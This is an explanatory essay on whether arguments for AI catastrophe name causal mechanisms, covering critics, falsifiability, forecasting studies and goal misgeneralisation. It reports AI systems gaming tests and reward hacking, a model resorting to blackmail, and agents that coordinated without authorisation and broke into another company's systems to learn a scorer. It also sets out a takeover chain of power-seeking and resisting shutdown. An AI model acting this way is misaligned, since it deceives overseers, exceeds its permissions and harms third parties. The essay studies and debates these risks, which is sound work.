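# Do arguments for AI catastrophe specify causal mechanisms, or do they rely on unknown unknowns?

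## The charge that AI catastrophe arguments give no mechanism

Arguments for AI catastrophe are arguments that artificial intelligence could drive humans extinct, or leave them alive but permanently unable to control their future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote a book about this risk, *Superintelligence*, in 2014. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the computer scientists who developed modern neural networks, signed it. In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made the case to general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

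Critics say that people who warn of AI catastrophe never explain how an AI system would cause one. These critics argue that the warnings rest on unknown unknowns, meaning possible outcomes or causes that nobody has yet thought of, and that anyone could give the same warning about any invention. Defenders answer that they have described the causes, some of them in detail.

### The charge in 2023

Nello Cristianini, a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of Bath, made this charge in a 2023 article on the extinction statement. He thought the signatories had created "a generic sense of alarm" without saying what they were afraid of. He argued that the people who make the claim have the burden of spelling out the danger.

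Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, admitted a week after the statement that he did not understand how AI could lead to extinction. In that letter to newsletter readers, *Existential Risk?* (2023), he promised to talk to people who thought it could. That October, in *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm* (2023), he reported that they had described two routes. A malicious person could use AI to make a biological weapon, or an AI system could drive humans extinct inadvertently, as humans have done to other species without noticing. Ng found the arguments "frustratingly vague and nonspecific" and thought they amounted to "it could happen". He added that he could not prove it won't happen, any more than he could prove that radio waves from Earth won't lead aliens to find us and wipe us out.

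The alien comparison is slightly odd for Ng's purpose, because the alien story does have a pathway. Radio waves leave Earth, and aliens detect them, travel here and attack. Describing the aliens' ships in detail would not make the story more credible, since nobody has evidence that anyone is listening. So Ng wants a reason to believe the steps as well as a description of them.

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, had objected to the method behind these arguments that June. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) asked, "What is the testable hypothesis? What would falsify the hypothesis?" and how anyone would know that a danger zone was near. The only reply he reported hearing was that sceptics can't prove a catastrophe won't happen. Both men have money in AI companies and questioned the motives of the people raising the alarm, but neither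 fact bears on whether a mechanism exists.

### The dispute over extinction estimates in 2026

The same charge came back in September 2026, to a much larger audience. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned as a researcher at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, his post drew over 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed him and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, that is, for making an AI far beyond human ability pursue the ends its makers intend.

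Neither man explained how the killing would happen. Coxon later acknowledged this, and Gulf News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* quotes him as saying it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios". Philip Ball, a science writer, complained in Prospect that journalists had hardly questioned the claims and had assumed that the people who make the technology must know best.

Much of the argument was then about how likely catastrophe is. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collected estimates of "p(doom)", the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has said 99.99%. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Hinton, whose own figure is 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". The estimates also refer to different events,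 since some people mean literal extinction and others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control.

Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, wrote that predictions of AI catastrophe vary widely "because we are clueless". The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) cited a group of nine expert forecasters who in 2023 gave a 30.5% chance to an AI catastrophe that kills most of humanity by 2200, and a study of 89 superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction) and other experts, who gave a 0.38% chance to extinction from AI by the end of this century. The two questions differ in outcome and date, which explains some of the gap but is unlikely to explain an eighty-fold difference. The gap suggests that forecasters share no method for estimating the risk. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who class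 extinction by AI as a "speculative" risk, also doubt the estimates. In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (2026), they judge the current figures no more rigorous than those of 2024.

All of this is reason to doubt the probability estimates, but it does not settle whether anyone has described a pathway to catastrophe. Two people can agree on every step of a process and still disagree widely about how likely it is.

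Other critics challenged the story behind the numbers. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, a CNN report, quoted Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University with a doctorate in microbiology. Xing objected to the step from designing a virus to having one. He said the parts have to come together in the right order and at the right temperature, and the whole thing collapses if one piece is out of place. He called the appeal to an unfathomable superintelligence "handwaving" that is fine for a debate, but said legislators need a chain of physical evidence with measurable consequences.

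In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, was willing to suppose that machines are superintelligent, that they want to take over and that nobody can unplug them. Even then, he argued, someone would have to explain how motive plus superintelligence leads to the annihilation of the whole species, and he had never seen anyone do so "with nuance and sophistication". Business Today's *Could AI really kill us all?* reported a narrower objection from a contributor to MIT Technology Review, who sees no realistic pathway that starts from present-day AI capabilities. Many defenders of the catastrophe arguments could accept this objection, since their warnings concern systems that do not exist yet.

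Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, approached the question through a standard formula from risk analysis:

R = H × E × V

Risk is the probability of a hazard, times the value of what it threatens (the exposure), times the vulnerability of that exposure to the hazard. In arguments for AI catastrophe, the exposure is every human life, but Sebastian Benthall could not find AI in the hazard term. In the case of an engineered supervirus, he argued, the hazard is the virus, and AI has only made it cheaper to build. If such a virus is feasible at all, somebody who would have built it with AI will build it later without AI. He concluded that people who fear this should be funding public health.

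The objection works best against scenarios in which a person uses AI as a tool, and even there the delay could matter, because vaccine makers might use the extra time. Benthall treats domination by AI systems as a separate case. He asks what makes humanity vulnerable to it, and thinks social scientists are better placed to find out than people who benchmark language models.

Academic papers on the subject do not obviously do better than posts on X. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk and found many bold claims with little support. Several of the papers tie loss of control to machine consciousness or self-awareness; in one, the author expects AI to develop motives once it becomes aware of its own mortality. The reviewers hold that scholars can only assess how plausible such futures are, not prove or disprove them.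 However, they searched only two journal databases, in September 2024, and they note that blogs, books and commentaries dominate this debate. The sample excludes Bostrom's book and the writings of Yudkowsky and Soares, so the review is better evidence about journals than about the strongest form of the argument.

### Three complaints in one

These critics make three different complaints, which people tend to treat as one, though each can be true while the other two are false. Xing and Marcus complain that nobody gives a pathway from AI to catastrophe. Andreessen complains that nobody can test the claim, and so does Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who told CNN that without falsifiability a claim resembles a religious argument. Ng complained in his June letter that the reasoning would condemn every new technology. He agreed with Andreessen that a moral panic greets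 each invention, and listed past fears that lifts caused brain fever, that cars were "the devil wagon" and that recorded sound harmed babies. By October he had made all three complaints.

A warning can be specific and testable without describing a mechanism. In 1961 the German paediatrician Widukind Lenz linked the sedative thalidomide to babies born with malformed limbs. He had case histories but could not explain how the drug caused the damage, and biologists did not identify the protein thalidomide binds to until 2010. Yet anyone could test his warning by comparing children whose mothers had taken the drug with children whose mothers had not, and the warning gave no reason to suspect other medicines.

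A warning can also specify a mechanism and still be hard to test. Michael Vermeer, who studies the security risks of new technology at the research organisation RAND, described in Scientific American how he and two colleagues put their scepticism aside and tried to work out how AI could cause extinction. They examined nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and deliberate manipulation of the climate. But in the L.A. Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), Vermeer argues that every forecast of extinction rests on "critical untestable assumptions" about how events will unfold, and is therefore a prophecy. An essay by the AI company Mechanize makes the same criticism of Yudkowsky and Soares.

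In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist and columnist Tim Harford (2026) traced part of the difficulty to the way people score forecasts. The psychologist Philip Tetlock made forecasters accountable by tying each prediction to an objective measure and a deadline, and then waiting, but nobody can do that with human extinction. Tetlock is now part of a project in which AI forecasters also predict smaller disasters that people can observe, starting at losses of a billion pounds or a thousand lives. The forecasters put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050.

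The complaint that an argument condemns everything can also apply to an argument that gives a mechanism. Suppose someone warns that a new machine will put people out of work, that the unemployed will riot and that the riots will bring down the government. Historians can check each step of this warning. But it applies to nearly every labour-saving machine since the power loom, and a government that acted on it consistently would have to ban them all.

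Answering one complaint therefore does not answer the others. A more detailed story does not answer Khlaaf's complaint, and a successful laboratory test of one step does not supply the steps Marcus finds missing.

### The argument from novelty

The reasoning that would condemn every new technology runs like this when someone writes it out in full:

1. The technology is new.
2. Because it is new, nobody knows all of its effects.
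3. So nobody can exclude the possibility that its effects include a catastrophe.
4. If nobody can exclude a catastrophe, alarm is justified.
5. Therefore alarm about this technology is justified.

Steps 1 to 3 are true of AI, but they were just as true of the lift, the car and the gramophone when each first went on sale. Anyone who accepts step 4 has to be alarmed about those as well. Philosophers say that such an argument proves too much, because the same reasoning leads to conclusions that almost nobody will accept. Since steps 1 to 3 are true in every case, step 4 must be false.

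It also fails in a less noticed way, because turning a technology down has unknown effects too. A government that refuses a new kind of vaccine cannot rule out that the vaccine would have stopped a future plague. Step 4 then justifies alarm about both refusing and approving the vaccine, so it doesn't help the government decide.

A novelty alarm is a warning based only on the fact that a technology is new and its effects are not fully known. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, came close to giving one when he told Axios that "we are just sailing in unknown waters". But he had first said that models are becoming superhuman in many of their abilities, which is a reason specific to AI.

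The words "cannot be ruled out" are not enough to identify a novelty alarm, because people use them both when nobody has examined a threat and when someone has examined it without settling the question. Vermeer and his colleagues examined three specific threats and found that anyone trying to cause extinction by those means would have to overcome large obstacles. They still wrote that they could not rule it out, because they judged those obstacles short of conclusive. Their statement therefore gives a reader information about the world, while the same words in step 3 show only that the technology is recent.

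Ng's list of old panics cannot show how often alarms have turned out to be right, because he took his examples from Pessimists Archive, a website that collects alarms that now look foolish. The list is therefore a poor reference class for AI, meaning a group of past cases used to estimate how a new case will turn out. It is a fair reply to someone who fears AI because it is new, but not to someone who fears it for another reason.

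### The chain that defenders offer

Such a reason would have to identify a property that AI has and a lift lacks, and show how harm follows from it. Defenders believe they have one. Developers train an AI system rather than writing out its behaviour line by line, and training can leave it with a misgeneralised goal, one that fits the training but differs from the intended goal, so that the system competently pursues the wrong thing in new conditions. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, more computers, more freedom to act and protection from shutdown, so a capable system will tend towards power-seeking, which means acquiring such things because they help it reach its goal. People might catch the fault in time, but once AI systems do the work of improving AI, there may be a rapid capability gain, an increase in ability so fast that people cannot find and correct faults between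 one stage and the next. The result would be a system with the wrong goal, a reason to resist correction and abilities that its overseers cannot match. It would take control permanently and might kill everyone in the process. In the CNN report that Scripps News carried, Soares explained that no malice is necessary, because if escaped AIs have any goal that more computers would serve, and do not care about people, they will by default reshape the world into one in which people cannot survive.

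This chain does not depend on AI being new, so it would not also count against the lift or the gramophone. That answers one complaint but not the other two. The chain also covers only some fears about AI. Ng's informants spoke of a malicious person with a bioweapon, which involves a different chain in which a human supplies the bad intention and nothing has to go wrong with the AI system's goals.

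Soares also deliberately leaves the exact method of killing unspecified, because he regards it as beside the point. He argues that a system that improves itself without human help would find methods that people cannot imagine, and that the AI that worries him could "start from almost nothing" and end up with nuclear weapons of its own, or with something more advanced. His argument therefore names the cause and the result, and relies on unknown unknowns only for the means. Marcus and Xing criticize this omission. Ng's "it could happen" is a broader accusation, since it implies that the rest of the causal chain is missing too.

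### Mechanisms, links and levels of detail

In this section, a mechanism is a stated chain of causes that leads from a technology to a harm. Each step in the chain is a link, and evidence can support or refute each link separately.

The idea comes from the philosophy of science, where Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver argued in *Thinking about Mechanisms* (2000) that biologists explain a phenomenon by describing its mechanism, meaning the parts involved, what each part does, and how they are organised to produce regular changes from a starting condition to an end condition. One of their examples was how a nerve cell passes a signal to its neighbour. They knew that scientists rarely have the whole description at once, and they called a description with gaps in its stages a mechanism sketch.

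Craver later distinguished how-possibly from how-actually accounts of mechanisms. A how-possibly account describes a process that could produce the result, though little evidence bears on whether it does. A how-actually account describes the process that actually produces it, and many accounts fall between the two. He also warned about filler terms such as "activate", "process" or "cause", which seem to describe a step but leave out how it happens. "Escapes", "outwits" and "takes over" can be filler terms in a warning about AI.

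Craver's distinctions suggest a rough scale for warnings, though the five levels below are not his. A hypothetical new food additive shows how they differ.

- Level 0: the warning amounts to "it cannot be ruled out". The additive is new, and nobody can be certain that it is harmless.
- Level 1: the warning names a source of danger. The additive is a chemical cousin of a compound that damages the liver.
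- Level 2: the warning describes a process step by step. Bacteria in the gut break the additive down, one of the products passes into the blood and reaches the liver, and there it blocks an enzyme that liver cells need to survive.
- Level 3: researchers have observed steps separately. One laboratory has watched gut bacteria make the product in a dish, another has found it in the blood of volunteers, and a third has seen it block the enzyme in rat cells. Nobody has followed the whole sequence in one person.
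- Level 4: scientists know the process well enough to calculate a risk or a safe limit. Say that each milligram eaten per day raises the product in the blood by 0.2 micrograms per litre, and that damage begins at 20. Then the harmful dose is 20 / 0.2 = 100 milligrams a day, and a regulator who divides by ten to protect unusually sensitive people arrives at a limit of 10.

Moving from level 1 to level 2 takes only imagination. Anyone who knows some chemistry could write the additive's level 2 story in an afternoon, and could write an equally plausible-sounding one about table salt. Ng's aliens already have a level 2 story, and one of its steps is true, since radio waves do leave Earth. A level 2 story does give researchers something to check. A toxicologist can't test the claim that harm "cannot be ruled out", but she can test whether gut bacteria make the product.

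The scale measures how well people understand a process, not how dangerous it is. An additive at level 4 may be harmless at any dose a person could eat. Lenz's warning about thalidomide was correct, though in 1961 it was at level 1 at most.

Links in the same chain can also be at different levels. Chemists might have measured precisely how the additive breaks down in the gut, while nobody has yet looked for the product in blood. A single grade for the whole chain would hide that gap, so each link needs its own grade.

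## Whether the predictions can be tested

Andreessen and Khlaaf both complained that the warnings about AI are unfalsifiable. Whether the complaint is fair depends on what "unfalsifiable" means, because people in the dispute use the word in three senses, and a claim can be unfalsifiable in one sense and testable in another.

### Three meanings of "unfalsifiable"

Warnings about AI are testable in principle, because some observation, at some time, could count for or against them. For example, the title claim of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would be false if somebody built a superintelligence by present methods and people were still alive a century later.

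A claim can't be tested before the event if only the event can settle it. If an engineer predicts that a bridge will collapse under 500 tonnes, nobody will know for certain until the bridge carries that load. She can still have good grounds for her prediction, because she can test the steel and check her calculations against other bridges. Predictions of extinction have the further problem that, if they come true, nobody will be left to learn from them.

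If a claim's holders can explain any result, the claim is compatible with every observation. For example, an astrologer who credits Jupiter with good months and blames Saturn for bad ones can account for any month. Some theories like this are vague. Others are clear, but their holders change them whenever a result goes against them. In both cases the problem is a bad theory rather than a practical difficulty in testing it.

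### Popper on existence and probability

The philosopher Karl Popper made falsifiability famous with a 1934 book, published in English as *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*. He pointed out that "All swans are white" is falsifiable because one black swan refutes it. "Somewhere there is a black swan" is not falsifiable, because a person who has searched every known lake may have missed one. But that claim was true, and Dutch sailors saw black swans in Western Australia in 1697.

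"An AI system will some day kill everyone" can't be falsified without searching the whole future, just as "there is a black swan" can't be falsified without searching every lake. A deadline would make the prediction falsifiable, as "there is a black swan on this pond now" is. The denial, "no AI system will ever kill everyone", is already falsifiable, since a single case would refute it. So only the optimist's claim passes Popper's test, but this difference comes from the grammar of the two claims and is not evidence for either.

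Probability claims also fail the test. A forecast that gives extinction a 10% chance by 2036 gives survival a 90% chance, so survival cannot refute it. Even very unlikely results don't strictly refute a probability claim, since a fair coin can land heads a hundred times in a row. Popper proposed that scientists should treat a probability claim as refuted when they can reproduce results that would be extremely unlikely if it were true. That works for coins and weather forecasts, where there are many trials, but human extinction can happen at most once.

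Popper proposed falsifiability to separate scientific claims from other kinds, but he denied that unfalsifiable claims are meaningless. He gave atomism as an example of an idea that guided scientists long before they could test it.

### "Functionally unfalsifiable"

In November 2025, the founders of Mechanize, which aims eventually to automate all valuable work, published the fullest statement of the charge that these predictions can't be tested. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) objected that Yudkowsky and Soares support their thesis with parables and almost no experiments. In the chapter that argues for misalignment, they counted about 800 words of fictional dialogue between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about an imaginary AI company.

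They ask for predictions about systems that people can examine now, not for evidence of an existing unfriendly superintelligence, which they admit would be unreasonable. They call a theory of deep learning (the method behind present AI) "functionally unfalsifiable" if it has consequences only for a future superintelligence. In the terms above, such a theory is untestable before the event.

Yudkowsky and Soares were making their arguments well before large language models, the kind of AI behind present chatbots, came into use. Barnett and colleagues say the two men foresaw neither these models nor how easily companies would get such capable systems to behave in a friendly way. More damagingly, the essay alleges that each time they replied that their theory had been compatible with the new evidence all along. If so, they are defending their theory the way astrologers defend their predictions.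 Barnett and colleagues leave open whether the two men reinterpret old claims or whether the claims were always too vague to be proved wrong.

In an online appendix to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares cite six cases from present systems that they think fit their theory that training gives AI systems alien drives. These include a Claude model that resorted to blackmail, another that regularly cheated on coding tasks, and a version of xAI's Grok that called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail, cheating and antisemitism are thoroughly human, that such episodes are rare, and that the list therefore supports the opposite conclusion.

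This reply is hard to reconcile with the essay's title. If six observations can count against a theory, the theory is not compatible with everything. Barnett and colleagues also write that the theory would most naturally lead people to expect AI systems that plot to kill everyone, and that users rarely if ever catch one doing so. A failed prediction is evidence against a theory. To be consistent, they must be arguing that the theory in its natural form has failed and that its defenders have retreated to a vaguer one.

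Yudkowsky and Soares explain the lack of observed plots by calling language models "noisy sources of evidence" about their own motives, because companies train them repeatedly until they talk in a friendly way. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office. He might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should think so without specific evidence. The comparison leaves out the training. If a manager had dismissed every employee who failed to bring cookies, the cookies would be weak evidence of generosity, though still no evidence of poison.

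S.K., a forum user who answered the essay point by point, adds that no existing model could survive without people or take over, so a model with such a goal would gain nothing by trying. He also cites behavior that is harder to call humanlike, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o developed a persona obsessed with spirals and urged users to post about it on Reddit.

### Three replies

Defenders of the catastrophe arguments say that predictions of a good outcome are just as hard to test as predictions of catastrophe. Suppose two engineers agree that a reservoir will fill over ten years, but one expects the dam to burst when it is full and the other expects it to hold. Neither forecast can be tested before then, so defenders say it would be unfair to hold this against only one of them.

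This is logically correct, but it does not make the two forecasts equally credible. Most dams hold, so without other evidence the optimist is more likely to be right. A sceptic about AI can similarly say that no technology has yet driven humans extinct. The pessimist needs a reason to think this dam is different, and he can look for one before the water rises by drilling into the concrete. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, a brief for policymakers from a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends separately assessing the strength of the evidence that a risk will occur and that it won't. Both can be weak at once, which a single probability would not show.

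The defenders also say they made predictions that others rejected. They expected general AI within a lifetime when many people thought it impossible, and they expected systems that act on their own rather than passive tools. But these predictions only distinguish them from people who doubted that AI would work. The futurist Ray Kurzweil also expected powerful AI, and he looked forward to it. Yudkowsky's more distinctive forecasts have done worse. He thought a small team with a few clever ideas might build the decisive system, and he gave much less weight to the enormous computing power that companies have since relied on.

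The last reply is that a warning needs less evidence than a claim of near certainty. S.K. supposes that superintelligence has a 20% chance of committing genocide and an 80% chance of creating a utopia, and concludes that nobody should build it until the chance of genocide is negligible. Barnett and colleagues mostly attack the claim of near certainty. They accept that cheating and flattery by AI systems are concerning, but object to inferring near-certain extinction from them. Refuting a 95% forecast does not show that the risk is small. But S.K. assumes the 20%, and anyone who wants governments to act on such a figure has to justify it.

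### A worked example

Bayes' theorem shows how to weigh evidence that doesn't refute a hypothesis outright. It starts from a prior, the probability someone gives the hypothesis before seeing the evidence, and then compares how likely that evidence would be if the hypothesis were true and if it were false. Here the hypothesis is that present training methods, applied to much more capable systems, would produce AI that takes control from humans if it can. The numbers here are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

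Take a prior of 20%. People then find that AI systems are polite and helpful in ordinary use. Someone who accepts the hypothesis expected this with a probability of 95%, because companies train for it, and someone who rejects it expected it at 99%. The new probability is

(0.20 × 0.95) / (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.99) = 0.190 / 0.982 ≈ 0.19

Millions of friendly conversations have moved the estimate from 20% to about 19%, because both sides saw them coming.

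Now go back to 20% and suppose that people instead find AI systems gaming their tests, that is, passing by tricks rather than by doing the task. Say that the hypothesis made this 60% likely and its denial 30%:

(0.20 × 0.60) / (0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.30) = 0.12 / 0.36 ≈ 0.33

The estimate rises from 20% to 33%. If systems had not gamed their tests, the same numbers would have lowered it to 0.08 / 0.64, or 12.5%. Anyone who counts test-gaming as evidence for the hypothesis must therefore have been willing to count its absence as evidence against it, whereas the astrologer never counts failed predictions against astrology.

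The two sides disagree about how likely each theory made the behaviour seen so far. Barnett and colleagues think the doom theory should have led people to expect hostile behaviour by now. If politeness was only 50% likely under that theory, observing it lowers the theory's probability from 20% to 11%. They also regard cheating as ordinary human behaviour that a model picks up from human examples. In that case both sides should have expected it equally, and it isn't evidence for either. The arithmetic doesn't show whose percentages are right. To test that, both sides would have to write them down before the results come in. Hardly anyone did, so the next best thing is to look at what people published years ago.

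### The prediction record

The clearest successful prediction is of reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues imagined a cleaning robot, rewarded for seeing no mess, that switches off its own vision. They expected such behaviour to become more common as AI systems and their surroundings grew more complex. By 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet was cheating on coding tasks, and even the Mechanize essay treats reward hacking as an established fact.

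The doom theory probably earns less credit for reward hacking than the example above suggests. The 30% there is probably too low, because people with no interest in extinction already knew about the problem. A reader commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of Barnett and colleagues' essay pointed out that engineers had met it long before. In 1998 two researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but forgot to penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. In 2004 a Lego robot that was rewarded for staying on a track learned to shuffle forwards and backwards along one straight stretch. Amodei and Olah's paper was about accidents in ordinary machine-learning systems and did not predict a catastrophe.

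Matthew Barnett, lead author of the Mechanize essay, had already examined a less successful forecast in a 2023 post, *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. Yudkowsky, Soares and others had written as if it would be very hard to specify what humans value in a form that a machine could use. Soares illustrated the difficulty with the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom floods the workshop because it was told only to carry water. Barnett argued that GPT-4 could already judge sensibly whether people would want a given outcome, so this part of the problem had turned out easier than they had suggested, and he thought they should admit it.

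Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a clever AI to misunderstand human values, and that the difficulty was making it care about them. Barnett had anticipated this reply and said he was instead asking whether people could get a usable description of human values out of a machine before superintelligence arrived.

The record partly supports both sides. Rob Bensinger's post *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care* distinguished knowing from caring in 2013, long before ChatGPT, which counts against the accusation of constant reinterpretation. But the older writings also dwell on specifying values, and that part of the argument is weaker than it was. Shifting the argument to caring also makes it hard to test, because there is no agreed test for whether a model cares about anything. Until someone devises one, this link in the argument may be compatible with every observation.

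Other critics treat the predictions as testable and check them against the evidence. In *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), Mohamed El Louadi of the University of Tunis compared the predicted chain from intelligence explosion to superintelligence to lethal misalignment with the record of 2023 to 2025. He found no system that had kept improving itself without people. In his account, self-improvement experiments made modest gains for a cycle or two and then levelled off, and human researchers devised every major new design. He also argues that ordinary safety techniques have cut catastrophic failures by orders of magnitude, and concludes that sixty years without an intelligence explosion should make people more sceptical.

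His evidence is weaker than it looks. His curve of progress has no sudden bend because he calculated it by feeding the growth in computing power into a formula that always gives a smooth result, however the models perform. He also notes that yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for AI models, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending on research rose nearly fivefold, but by then the best models were scoring around 90% and could not have gained another 16 points. The sixty years are weak evidence too, because for most of them no computer was nearly powerful enough, so both sides expected nothing to happen.

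El Louadi's record also ends in November 2025. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and people still supervise the work, so this is not the self-sustaining process El Louadi was looking for, but it does make it harder to say that humans do all the inventing.

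The other, more troubling change came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates dangerous abilities in AI, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to find out how the test's scorer worked. Nobody had documented test-gaming on this scale in 2025, and no one had authorised the agents to coordinate. The attack is not evidence that they wanted to harm people. El Louadi's "none observed" still holds for lethal misalignment, but not for AI systems acting together against their operators' wishes.

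### Sceptical and concerned forecasters

In 2023 researchers asked both sides of the AI-risk debate to name in advance what would change their minds. The study was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It followed a tournament by the same group in which specialists and generalists argued for four months and neither side persuaded the other much (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, 2025). The Forecasting Research Institute outlined the study in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024), and Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published it in Risk Analysis as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

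The institute recruited 22 people. The sceptical group had nine superforecasters and two specialists. The concerned group had eleven specialists, whom the researchers found through the effective altruism movement and through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. For eight weeks both groups read, debated online and held video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours, and the median concerned participant put in 31.

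At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance to an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 25%. (Existential catastrophe here includes the collapse of civilisation as well as extinction.) By the end the figures were 0.12% and 20%, and many of those who changed their estimates did not attribute the change to the discussion. Misunderstanding doesn't explain the stalemate, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Stalemates like this aren't very unusual either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of researchers who had taken part in adversarial collaborations, in which only about 34% reported a clear change of belief.

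The participants then looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would, on average, shift their estimates the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. A yes would worry the sceptics, who distrusted theoretical arguments but were willing to respond to demonstrations, and a no would reassure the concerned group. So at least these forecasters held views that evidence could count against. The wording of such questions matters, though. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post wondered whether one of them required an AI that could infiltrate secure private computing clusters, which he thought much harder than the other criteria.

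The institute calculated that one of the top cruxes would close about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points that separated a median pair. This is an average over both possible answers, so a surprising answer could move someone further. The average is very small, but as the institute remarks, the two sides would probably disagree less already if one question could be expected to settle most of their disagreement. The groups also wanted different evidence. The concerned participants' best questions were mostly about alignment research, while the sceptics cared more about lethal technologies and harmful power-seeking. Questions about economic effects and progress in many AI abilities, which take up much of the public argument, were poor cruxes for both groups.

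Both groups expected AI to outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% in the concerned group. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. They disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people in every domain, how often it would acquire goals that might lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics.

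## Goals that generalise wrongly

The sceptical and concerned forecasters disagreed partly about how often AI systems would acquire goals that might lead to extinction. Defenders of the catastrophe arguments expect training to produce misgeneralised goals by accident.

Developers score a system only on its behaviour, and a procedure called gradient descent adjusts its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what it does, to raise the score. If two goals would produce identical behaviour in every training situation, they earn identical scores, so the scores can't favour either one. The system still ends up with one of them, but nobody can see which until it meets a situation in which the two goals call for different actions.

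### The agent that ran past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstration of goal misgeneralisation. They trained an agent (a system that chooses actions) to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. They used reinforcement learning, which makes actions that lead to reward more likely. Reaching the coin earned 10 points, and nothing else earned any. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" earned the same reward.

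The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the enemies and cleared the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the displaced coin 59.13% of the time, against 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at staying alive.

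Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agent had learned to head for the wall at the end of each level or simply to go right. They made the wall permeable, and the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. But the critic, the part of the training system that estimates how promising a situation is, gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall. One training run had therefore produced two different wrong goals, one in the agent's behaviour and one in the critic. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, trained agents on the same game and found signs that the agent's internal state did not represent the coin at all. If so, the agent had never learned to notice coins, rather than noticing them and preferring the wall.

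Langosco and colleagues made the agent much more likely to go for the coin by placing it randomly in just 2% of the training levels. But they knew which two goals to separate because they had created the ambiguity themselves. The original training levels already varied a great deal in layout and difficulty, but this did not help because the coin never moved. A developer who has not thought of the wrong goal a model might learn does not know what to vary in its training.

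### Misgeneralised goals, bad rewards and incompetence

The coin game also shows how a misgeneralised goal differs from two more familiar faults, incompetence and a badly specified reward. An incompetent agent might fall into the lava. If the designers had carelessly rewarded the agent for moving right, it would have run past the coin and still scored highly. The real agent had a correct reward and the skill to earn it, but in the new levels it competently did something that scored badly.

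Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, turned this into a definition that covers any learning system. A goal has misgeneralised if, in new conditions, the system is capable of the intended task but its behaviour fits some other goal that also fitted the training, instead of the intended one. They count a system as capable of a task if a little further tuning would make it do the task well.

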